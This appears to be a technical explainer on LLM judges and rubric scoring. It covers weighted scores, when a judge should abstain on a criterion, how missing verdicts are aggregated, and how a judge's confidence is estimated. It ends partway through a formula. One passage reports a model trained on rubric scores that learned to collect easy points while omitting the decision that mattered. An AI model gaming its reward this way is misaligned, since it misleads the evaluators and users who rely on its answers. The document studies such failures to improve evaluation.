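# When automated judges should abstain on a criterion, and how to aggregate partial scores

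## Judges, rubrics and missing verdicts

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually the output of another language model. Developers use one when no program can check the answer. A compiler can catch broken code and a script can compare a sum with its known result, but neither can tell whether a reply to a worried patient gives sound advice. In early setups such as MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark from 2023, the judge read the whole reply and returned one overall grade. Judges now often grade each requirement separately, which exposes cases hidden by an overall grade, where the judge has no sound basis for deciding whether a requirement is met. The judge can then guess or abstain, and if it abstains, someone has to decide how the missing verdict affects the total score.

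The list of requirements is called a rubric, a term from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields a single judgment. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as clarity and accuracy. An atomic rubric divides quality into statements that are either true or false of a response. Each requirement that the judge decides separately is a criterion.

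The rubrics in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarize clinical evidence, are fairly typical. A response earns points for the right conclusion, the right degree of certainty about it, its citations and reporting harms. It loses points if it invents a citation, claims more than the evidence supports or refuses to answer. Each test item carries 10 to 12 positive points. People with domain knowledge write some rubrics, and language models write others. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write a new rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for every prompt.

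*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source framework that calls the judge separately for each criterion, because a judge that considers several at once tends to conflate them. Each call returns a verdict, usually "met" or "unmet", with a sentence or two of explanation.

### From verdicts to a score

Every criterion has a weight, a number that expresses how much it matters. The rubric's author can set the weights by hand; *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also lists methods that learn them from preference data or adjust them during training. Write $w_i$ for the weight of criterion $i$ and $v_i$ for its verdict, with 1 for met and 0 for unmet. The standard score is then

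$$\text{score} = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right).$$

The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total positive weight, with any result below 0 set to 0 and any result above 1 set to 1. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework computes this score, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how training on rubric scores affects models, gives it as the standard choice. Gunjal and colleagues explain that the division makes scores comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length or in weights.

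If a rubric has four criteria, A, B, C and D, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the total positive weight is 10. A response Y that meets A and B but fails C and D scores (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7.

Faults enter through penalty criteria, which have negative weights. The polarity can confuse a newcomer, since "met" on a penalty criterion means that the fault is present. Suppose the rubric had a fifth criterion, E, with weight −2, for invented citations. If Y contained one, its numerator would fall from 7 to 5 and its score to 0.5. The denominator would stay at 10, because only positive weights count there. A response free of invented citations gains nothing from E; it merely avoids the loss. (Where a rubric consists of penalties alone, Rao and Callison-Burch start the score at 1 and subtract the share of penalty weight that the response triggers.)

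Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase faults positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", and give them positive weights, so a clean response earns points and the weights are added to the denominator. When every criterion has a verdict, the two conventions differ mainly in scale. A missing verdict makes the difference more awkward, because an unresolved "avoids misinformation" criterion has a weight that can be removed from the denominator, while an unresolved penalty has none.

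With verdicts of 0 and 1, a score can't exceed the clip's upper limit, but it can fall below the lower one. Enough penalties make the numerator negative, and then a bad response and a much worse one both score 0. Some evaluators avoid clipping individual grades and clip only the benchmark's mean. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of AI models on medical tasks, does this for one benchmark, averaging 4,200 grades per model before clipping, so a negative grade still lowers the average.

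The same weighted sum works when verdicts take values between or beyond 0 and 1. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) spreads 100 points evenly over the applicable criteria of a dimension and, on several dimensions, multiplies each share by 1 for met, 0.5 for partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One response met one of seven applicable criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 100/7 × 2.5 = 35.71.

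### What the score is for

One use is to compare systems by running each on the same tasks and ranking their average scores. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for three commercial research agents on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 criteria weighted from 1 to 3. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's agent scored 0.692, OpenAI's 0.620 and xAI's 0.579. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the order stayed the same, but the gap between the top two shrank from 0.07 to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. Gaps like these amount to about one verdict per question. The benchmark's averages imply some 14 criteria per question with a total weight near 26, so one verdict on a weight-2 criterion moves a question's score by about 0.08. If judges withheld about one more verdict per question for one agent than for another, the ranking could depend on how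 withheld verdicts are counted.

The other use is training. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes responses, receives a number for each (the reward) and shifts toward the kind of response that scored higher. For mathematics and code, a program can compute the reward. Rubrics extend the method to open-ended tasks, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this makes it strongly dependent on the quality of the judge. *EvoRubrics* (2026) uses the same normalized rubric score to rank systems and as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had GPT-4o-mini grade them and updated the policy on the grades. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, their best variant beat training on a judge's rubric-free ratings by up to 31 percent in relative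 terms. That variant gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating. The weighted sum did less well overall, but it is easier to inspect and, unlike the single rating, lets anyone see when a particular criterion has no verdict.

Training rarely uses the raw reward. The direction of the update depends on the advantage, which is a response's reward minus the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. A response with reward 0.7 among others that average 0.5 has an advantage of +0.2, so it becomes more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this leave-one-out version and a similar one that compares each response with the mean of the whole group. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that the two differ only by a constant factor and always have the same sign. Because both versions subtract a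 mean, a scoring error that raises every response to a prompt by the same amount cancels out, and only errors that differ between responses change the advantage.

Training also magnifies errors that an evaluation would only record. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that the optimization loop can amplify even small systematic biases in scoring. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a measured example. Training the small model Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with the standard weighted sum raised its score on HealthBench's own criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician criteria, which the training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to collect easy points and to bury or omit the decision that mattered. Keeping the same criteria but giving credit only when all the criteria in a group were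 met recovered about a third of the loss. The experiment did not involve abstention, but it shows that the way verdicts are combined into a total can change what a model learns, even when the criteria stay the same.

### One verdict short

Now let a second response, X, answer the same prompt as Y, under the original four criteria. The judge finds that X meets A and C and fails D. About B it cannot tell. Perhaps B asks whether the reply agrees with an attached laboratory report, and the attachment never reached the judge. The formula becomes

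$$\frac{4 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot v_B + 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0}{10} = 0.6 + 0.3\,v_B,$$

and there it stops, since $v_B$ has no value. If X in fact meets B, the score is 0.9; if it does not, 0.6. Y's 0.7 lies between the two, so the missing verdict settles which response ranks higher. In training it would settle more than that. With X and Y as the only two samples, X's advantage is either +0.2 or −0.1, and the update pushes the policy toward responses like X or away from them.

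The usual definitions don't allow for this case. Gunjal and colleagues define a criterion as a function that returns 0 or 1 for every prompt and response, so a judge has to pick one even when it can only guess. The guess then counts as much in the sum as a well-grounded verdict, and the total doesn't show that it was a guess. Rao and Callison-Burch list such forced judgments among the known weaknesses of LLM judges, and their framework adds a third label, "cannot assess". A judge abstains when it withholds a verdict on a criterion, for whatever reason.

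A system that allows abstention needs rules for when the judge withholds a verdict and how a withheld verdict affects the total. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a rubric-guided training system as a list of components, including an evaluator that scores each criterion and an aggregator that turns those scores into feedback for the policy. The first rule belongs to the evaluator and the second to the aggregator. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework instructs the judge to abstain rarely, for reasons such as a missing attachment or garbled text, and never just because the response fails the criterion. For aggregation, the framework offers four ways to handle a withheld verdict and by default drops the criterion from the calculation. Across such rules, X's total ranges from 0.6 to about 0.86.

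Separating abstention from aggregation is useful because an evaluator who has stored the verdicts can recompute every total under another rule in seconds, without calling the judge again. Changing when the judge abstains changes the verdicts themselves and may require a new run. But the two choices should be made together, since giving no points for an abstention makes a cautious judge score harshly, while dropping the criterion bases the total only on the remaining criteria.

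Evaluation designers already make the second decision, often in a line of the methods section. *InclusionMed* deals with whole runs rather than single criteria. It counts runs that time out or remain invalid after retries as failures and keeps them in the denominator. *EvidenceAgentBench* divides only by the points active for an item, so its criterion on reported harms counts for the 61 items whose source reports a harm or a second outcome and is dropped for the rest. That is reasonable where a criterion is not applicable, because there is no true verdict to leave out of the total. B does have a true verdict, since X either agrees with the laboratory report or contradicts it. Dividing by the remaining weight would treat a fact that the judge could not see as though it did not exist.

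## Why a judge may have no verdict on a criterion

Suppose instead that B, the weight-3 criterion about the laboratory report, has no verdict because the patient never sent a report, so the reply has nothing to agree with. Dropping B is then correct, and X scores 6/7, or about 0.86. If the report exists but the judge never received it, 0.86 is wrong whatever the report contains. The judge may return the same label in both cases, so whoever computes the total needs to know why the verdict is missing.

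A judge may have no verdict on a criterion for five common reasons: the criterion may not apply, the judge may not have access to the evidence, the call to the judge may fail, the judge may not know enough, or the criterion may have more than one reasonable reading. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, model every abstention as hiding the verdict, "met" or "unmet", that the judge would have chosen if it could not abstain. This is useful for studying judges, but a hidden choice is different from a true verdict, because a judge that cannot abstain will choose something even when the criterion makes no sense for the task.

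### Criteria that do not apply

Rao and Callison-Burch built CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations, to test judges on different kinds of criteria. One criterion rates how specific the chatbot's reply is. Some users ask for a definition or pose a philosophical question, which doesn't call for a concrete recommendation. The right label for those conversations is "not applicable", however capable the judge, because no true rating exists.

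Penalty criteria rarely require the judge to abstain. A reply that mentions no medicine can't trigger a penalty for recommending an unsafe dose, so the judge can return "unmet" and the score doesn't change. Positive criteria are more troublesome. Rao and Callison-Burch define "unmet" as the absence of what the criterion describes. On a literal reading, a reply with no reason to mention a dose fails the criterion "names the correct dose" and loses the points.

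The rubric's author can write the condition into the criterion, as in "if the reply recommends a medicine, it names the correct dose". The judge then also needs an instruction for what to return when the condition is false. Returning "met" would award points the reply did not earn, while "not applicable" would reduce the score's denominator.

### Evidence the judge cannot see

An AI agent that books travel may end a conversation by writing that it has booked the flight. A judge that reads only the conversation cannot check this claim, because any reservation would be recorded in a database. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026, uses this example to distinguish the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome, meaning the state of the environment at the end.

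Here a true verdict exists, and anyone with access to the database could find it, so the best remedy is to supply the evidence. For the flight, a few lines of code can look up the reservation without a judge. The guide also describes a customer-support agent whose reply must rest on the results of a policy lookup, and the evaluator can put those results into the judge's prompt. The judge should abstain when the evidence can't be supplied, for example when neither it nor the evaluator can open a cited source.

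A judge can easily confuse evidence it can't access with evidence the response never gave. Suppose a criterion requires the response to support its dosage advice with a source. The judge can fail a response that cites nothing. If the response cites a paper that the judge can't open, the judge can confirm that there is a source but not that the paper supports the advice. One workable rule is to mark the criterion "unmet" if the response should have provided the missing evidence, and to abstain if the evaluator should have. Without a rule like this, a response could avoid failing a criterion by giving the judge nothing to check.

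A judge can't always tell from the text alone whether the model or the evaluation software caused a problem. A reply may refer to an attached table that the judge can't see, either because the model never made one or because the software dropped the file. A list of the files included in the original response would let the judge tell which happened. Garbled text poses the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch give it as an example of grounds for abstaining, which is sensible if a conversion step damaged the text, but a model that wrote gibberish has failed.

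### Failed calls

Sometimes the judge could decide but no usable verdict arrives, because the call times out, the judge refuses to discuss the subject, or its output is unreadable. Rao and Callison-Burch have their judge answer in JSON, a structured text format that one missing bracket can make unreadable to a program. These failures don't affect the true verdict, and the first remedy is to call again. If repeated calls fail, the evaluator should record a failed call separately from the judge's own abstentions.

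Many evaluators don't distinguish between the reasons a judge may have no verdict. For their paper on agreement metrics, Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and similar evaluators. Some of these excluded ties, invalid outputs, refusals and "cannot assess" answers, while others counted them under a valid label. Almost none presented this as a deliberate choice.

A technical fault can also produce a wrong verdict, which is harder to notice than a missing one. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on the benchmark CORE-Bench. Anthropic traced part of the shortfall to a rigid check that penalized the answer "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Other causes were ambiguous task descriptions and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce. The model scored 95 percent after the faults were fixed and the agent had a less restrictive setup.

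### Questions beyond the judge's knowledge

A judge may have every document a specialist would need and still lack the knowledge to decide. For example, a small model can understand a reply about an enzyme without knowing whether the reply names the right enzyme. As with missing evidence, the criterion still has a correct verdict. The remedy is to use a more capable judge or ask a question this one can answer.

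A reference answer changes the judge's question from whether an answer is correct to whether it matches the reference. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), the judge receives a question, a model's answer and the correct answer, and decides only whether the two answers match. This still takes some judgment, because a correct answer may be worded differently or include extra text, but it takes much less knowledge than judging correctness without a reference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models that had answered a question incorrectly could still grade answers to it accurately once they had the reference.

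The judge also has to rely on the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which examines failures that stem from judges' own knowledge, holds that a judge should ideally follow the reference it receives. A judge that relies on its own knowledge instead gives a confident verdict on a different question. References can also become outdated. Anthropic notes that in research tasks, the correct answer changes as the underlying sources do. And many criteria in open-ended rubrics, such as whether advice to wait was sensible, have no reference answer at all.

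Human graders can also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. *Judging the Judges* (2024) told graders in this position to mark the answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect", and then reviewed those cases. These labels record which way the grader leans, which "cannot assess" does not. They only help when the grader notices that it lacks the knowledge, and a language model that doesn't notice will return an ordinary verdict.

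### Criteria with more than one reading

Careful people with all the evidence and expertise they need can still disagree if the criterion is unclear. An apparent example comes from Rao and Callison-Burch, who had Gemini 3 Flash grade student answers from RiceChem, a dataset of 1,240 chemistry exam answers that people had already graded. One question had a criterion for fully explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy, and another for partially explaining it. On the partial-explanation criterion, the judge agreed with the human grader in only 5 of 32 cases, mostly because it awarded credit that the human had withheld.

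Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to a known difficulty with partial credit, but their weights suggest a more specific reason. The highest score in the data, 7.9, equals the sum of every weight except the one for a partial explanation, so the human graders seem to have given partial credit only in place of full credit. A judge that considers each criterion in a separate call doesn't have this information, and read literally, a full explanation also meets the criterion for a partial one.

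The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what its author meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". This distinction affects how to aggregate scores. The chemistry criterion appears to be ambiguous, in that its authors knew what they meant and so a true verdict exists. One more sentence in the criterion would let the judge find it. A vague criterion may have no single true verdict, even for its author.

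*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when items may have more than one correct rating. For example, raters may reasonably differ on whether a long reply is helpful. The paper compares asking raters to pick one option (forced choice) with asking them to mark every option that seems reasonable. The marked options form a response set, which can contain "yes", "no" or both.

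Forced choice hides how a rater who accepts both answers picks between them. Let $\theta_{\text{yes}}$ be the share of raters who find only "yes" reasonable and $\theta_{\text{both}}$ the share who find both answers reasonable. Let $f$ be the probability that a rater who accepts both picks "yes". Leaving careless errors aside, their model gives

$$P(\text{yes}) = \theta_{\text{yes}} + f\,\theta_{\text{both}}.$$

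Suppose 20 percent of people accept only "yes", 30 percent accept only "no" and 50 percent accept both. If those who accept both pick "yes" only 20 percent of the time ($f = 0.2$), then 30 percent of all people answer "yes" and the majority label is "no". Over repeated runs, a judge accepts the same answers in the same proportions, but it always picks "yes" when it accepts both, so it answers "yes" 70 percent of the time. An evaluator who compares it with the majority label will conclude that it is too lenient, although it differs from the people only in how it chooses when it accepts both answers.

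Forced-choice ratings can lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge. The later conference version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. Judges selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than judges selected with response sets.

Something similar may explain why the two judges disagreed on ResearcherBench, the set of AI research questions on which Rao and Callison-Burch compared three research agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave different verdicts in 600 of 2,793 cases. In 452 of those, Gemini chose "met" and Claude chose "unmet", which looks more like a difference in how they resolve doubt than random error. They also disagreed on 28 percent of the criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 21 percent overall. But a difference in competence could produce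 the same pattern, and nobody checked which of the disputed verdicts were correct.

The easiest remedy is to rewrite the criterion before grading starts. Anthropic suggests writing tasks and criteria so that two experts working independently would reach the same verdict. A rule can settle a recurring doubt in advance. For example, the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* count "December" as incorrect when the reference answer is "December 20". Guerdan and colleagues show that when a concept stays vague, a "maybe" option can capture information that a forced choice loses, provided that raters must use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. "Maybe" then means that the criterion allows either answer, whereas "cannot assess" means that the judge lacks information. Because a vague criterion may have no single correct label, Guerdan and colleagues aim to estimate how reasonable answers are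 distributed among raters.

### How the prompt asks for abstention

Whether a judge abstains for any of these reasons depends partly on its instructions. Anthropic recommends giving the judge a way to abstain, such as answering "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't make up a basis for a verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch guard more against unnecessary abstentions. Their prompt for met-or-unmet criteria tells the judge to abstain rarely and not to answer "cannot assess" when it can make a reasonable inference. The prompt also allows a response to satisfy a criterion implicitly, through context or tone, which leaves fewer occasions to abstain.

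Their caution is reasonable, since a judge that can easily abstain can skip the hard cases, but there is little evidence for either wording. Rao and Callison-Burch tested how their results changed with the order of options, worked examples and panels of judges, but did not test the effect of the abstention instructions separately. Anthropic presents its advice as a lesson from practice and gives no measurements.

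For criteria with several options, such as a scale from vague to specific, the framework has a "not applicable" option, which version 1.5.3 adds automatically. Despite the option's name, the instructions say the judge should use it only for questions it cannot answer, and the examples are again missing attachments and garbled text. If the response fits none of the options well, the judge should pick the closest. An evaluator who finds this label in the results can't tell whether the criterion was irrelevant or the evidence was missing, and the two cases should be scored differently. The met-or-unmet prompt has a label for missing evidence but none for irrelevance.

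A safer design would offer separate labels for a criterion that doesn't apply, evidence that is missing, a question the judge can't answer and a criterion with more than one reasonable verdict. The software can record failed calls by itself. Rao and Callison-Burch require a short explanation with every verdict, which partly substitutes for separate labels because a reader can often find the cause there. However, they caution that a model may construct such explanations after the fact.

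Separate labels would also help when an evaluator compares a judge with people. In their paper on agreement metrics, Rao and Callison-Burch observe that judges typically abstain because the response lacks evidence, while human annotators abstain because the criterion is ambiguous for that case. A judge and a person may therefore both abstain on a criterion for different reasons.

### Disagreement over what applies

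A judge and a rubric's author can also disagree about whether a criterion applies. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini 3 Flash with the reference labels for specificity on all 100 conversations in CHARM-100, in a run that came before the version 1.5.3 prompts.

| | Judge: not applicable | Judge: gave a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: not applicable | 6 | 3 |
| Reference: gave a rating | 10 | 81 |

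The judge chose "not applicable" 16 times and the reference 9 times, but they both chose it in only 6 conversations. Raw agreement is 87 percent, but two raters who used the label at random at these same rates would agree 78 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.41.

When Rao and Callison-Burch computed the judge's accuracy on specificity, they left out all 19 conversations that either the judge or the reference had labelled "not applicable". In ten of these, only the judge had used that label. According to the published label counts, the reference had rated five of those ten replies "somewhat vague" and five "moderately specific", with none at either end of the scale. The judge handled the middle of the scale badly in general, and rated all 21 of the remaining "moderately specific" replies "very specific". It may have used "not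 applicable" when a reply was hard to place on the scale. The ten replies may equally have answered questions on the border between definition and advice, which the dataset includes on purpose. The published counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The reference labels may be wrong, because a language model wrote both the labels and the conversations. A second round of annotation, done without access to the original labels, matched them on applicability in all 50 conversations it covered. This is weak evidence that the applicability labels are right, because only three of the 50 conversations were labelled "not applicable".

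The framework counted a criterion toward a reply's score only if the judge labeled it applicable. Specificity carries 6 of the rubric's 43 points, so ten replies were scored without about a seventh of the rubric, although the reference included a specificity rating for them. Three others were scored on specificity although the reference had marked it as not applicable. In CHARM-100, whether a criterion applies depends on the user's question, not the reply, so an evaluator could decide this once per question, before any system answers, and grade every reply to that question on the same criteria.

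## Estimating how sure a judge is about one criterion

An automated judge doesn't always abstain when it should, so evaluators also estimate its confidence in each verdict, which is the probability from 0 to 1 that the verdict is correct. They can then withhold verdicts with low confidence. A verdict usually counts as correct if it matches the verdict of a human expert or the majority of several people.

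### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of correct verdicts, so that about 80 percent of the verdicts with confidence 0.8 are correct. To check this, an evaluator takes verdicts with human labels, sorts them into bins by confidence and compares each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. An invented example with 100 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
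|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert = 0.1 \cdot 0.10 + 0.3 \cdot 0.10 + 0.6 \cdot 0.15 = 0.13.$$

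Accuracy is below confidence in every bin, so this judge is overconfident. The ECE depends on where the evaluator draws the bins, so many studies also report the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one).

Ranking is a separate property, usually measured by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example has an AUROC of 0.61 if all the verdicts in a bin share one confidence.

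A judge that reported 0.74 for every verdict in the example would be perfectly calibrated, because 74 of the 100 are correct. But its AUROC would be 0.5, so the evaluator would have no reason to withhold one verdict rather than another. Halving every confidence in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.61 but raises the ECE, over the same three groups, to 0.305.

An evaluator needs only a good ranking to withhold the least certain tenth of the verdicts, but needs calibrated confidence scores to weigh the cost of a human check against the cost of a wrong verdict. Suppose a check costs a tenth as much as a wrong verdict. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 10 percent, so the evaluator accepts every verdict with confidence above 0.9. But in the example, those verdicts are wrong 20 percent of the time, so accepting one costs twice as much, on average, as checking it.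 With enough labelled verdicts, the evaluator can correct the scores, here by replacing 0.95 with 0.80. This correction doesn't change the order of the verdicts, so it can't fix a poor ranking.

### Confidence from a single call

A language model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. At the point where the judge writes its verdict, an evaluator can read the probability of "yes" or "no". Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, take the 20 likeliest tokens and add up the probabilities of all spellings of the chosen verdict, such as "yes" and "Yes":

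$$C_{\text{token}} = \sum_{t \in T_{\text{verdict}}} p(t).$$

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) instead normalizes the probability over "yes" and "no". Neither version requires the model to generate anything beyond the verdict, but both require the provider to expose token probabilities. The signal is doubtful for judges that reason before they answer. Their reasoning has often settled the verdict before they state it, so a high probability may show only that the verdict follows from the reasoning. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) tested seven reasoning judges on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is objectively correct. A score based on the highest token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.64.

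The evaluator can also ask the judge for a number. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ask for a rating $c$ from 1 to 10 along with the verdict and rescale it:

$$C_{\text{stated}} = \frac{c-1}{9}.$$

Asking a judge to state its confidence takes one call and works with any model. In an experiment close to rubric grading, seven open-weight models each decided whether a student's science answer met a single rubric item. Stated confidence was the best calibrated of three signals, with an average expected calibration error of 0.166, compared with 0.235 for token probability. Still, 86 percent of the values from these two signals exceeded 0.8, while accuracy ranged from 70 to 78 percent. A threshold of 0.5 would have withheld almost no verdicts.

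Stated confidence did worse in other tests. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6-terra to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions of each die. Lail had set the biases, so the model's true error was known exactly. The model's confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but fell to 0.4 when it mentioned only that the die was weighted, although the error was practically the same. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered multiple-choice legal questions. When no option was correct, it still picked one 60 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Neither task is rubric grading, but both show a recent model reporting near-certainty without any basis. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026)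 found that stated confidence changes with the format in which the prompt requests it, and advises against relying on it alone.

### Agreement across repeats and rewordings

Another approach is to run the same call $n$ times and measure how often the verdicts agree. If $k$ of them are "met", the confidence in the majority verdict is

$$C_{\text{repeat}} = \frac{\max(k,\, n-k)}{n}.$$

The remainder, $1 - C_{\text{repeat}}$, is the flip rate. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each and found a mean flip rate of 13.6 percent. The median was only 4 to 6 percent, so a minority of difficult pairs caused most of the flips. On average, a majority of 11 repeats was enough to match the majority of all 50 with 95 percent probability. Yagubyan deliberately paired responses of similar quality, which makes flips more likely than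 in ordinary grading.

Repeating a judgment $n$ times multiplies the cost by $n$, and the evidence is mixed on whether the result is worth it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports that agreement among samples separated right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence, at ten times the cost. Agreement did worse in rubric grading. The table gives averages over three datasets for the four larger models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested; the AUROC column averages their published values.

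| Signal | Calls | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.142 | 0.63 |
| Token probability | 1 | 0.242 | 0.64 |
| Agreement among five repeats | 5 | 0.221 | 0.55 |

Token probability ranked verdicts about as well as stated confidence did, but its calibration error was much larger. Agreement among the five repeats ranked verdicts poorly because all five were the same in 89.5 percent of cases across the whole experiment, so those cases all had an agreement score of 1 and couldn't be ranked against each other.

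Rewording the prompt exposes a kind of instability that repetition misses. When Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, use this as a signal for single criteria. They put each criterion to the judge in $N = 6$ wordings and average the verdicts:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v_n.$$

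If five of the six wordings produce "met", $\hat v$ is 0.83. A value near 0.5 means the verdict depends on the phrasing. The method works at temperature 0, where repeating the same prompt reveals little because the setting removes deliberate randomness from the judge's output. Someone has to check that the wordings mean the same thing, since otherwise the judge may be answering different questions.

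### Consistent and wrong

Repetition measures how much a verdict varies, not how often it is correct. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR^2*, treat repeated verdicts on one response as independent draws that come out "met" with probability $q$. The mean of $K$ verdicts then has expected value $q$ and variance $q(1-q)/K$, so more repeats give a more precise estimate of $q$. But $q$ describes the judge's behavior, and it can equal 1 for a criterion that the response fails, in which case every repeat returns the same wrong verdict.

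A judge often gives the same wrong verdict on every vote. In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' experiment, the majority verdict was correct about 74 percent of the time. Even if every split vote had ended in a wrong verdict, roughly 15 of every 100 verdicts would have been both unanimous and wrong. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 criterion verdicts with human labels and tested majority voting on a fifth of them. Accuracy rose over the first three to five votes and then hardly changed, because more votes can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

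A more consistent judge may even be worse. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores on three repeats 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 92.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores agreed less with people's. On mathematics, its correlation with human ratings was 0.03, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 0.51. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes gathered about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 but also a strong bias toward responses in one position. For Qwen 3 8B, the response in the favored position won about 69 percent of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders.

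A judge's consistency also depends partly on its settings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that the sampling temperature accounted for 38 to 100 percent of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Temperature barely changed how harshly each judge graded, so averaging more repeats gave a more precise estimate of a biased score. Yin and colleagues report that, compared with letting the judge reason at high effort, always choosing the most likely token made verdicts more consistent but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15 percent.

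A verdict may be stable only because the judge overlooks what matters. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited texts in ways that either preserved or changed their meaning. Seven judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when the meaning was preserved but only 0.319 for changing it when the meaning changed. They were better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain, which is a concern for any rubric that assesses whether claims are stated with the right degree of certainty.

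A split vote is a good reason to doubt a verdict, even though a unanimous vote is only weak evidence that the verdict is correct. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and Tang (2026) removed low-consensus grades and found that the remaining grades were more accurate.

### Panels and simulated annotators

Different models might not repeat each other's mistakes. An evaluator can send the criterion to a panel of judges, at the cost of one call per model, and use the share that agree as the confidence. This overstates the evidence when the judges' errors coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert a panel of $n$ judges into an effective number of independent ones, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

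$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}.$$

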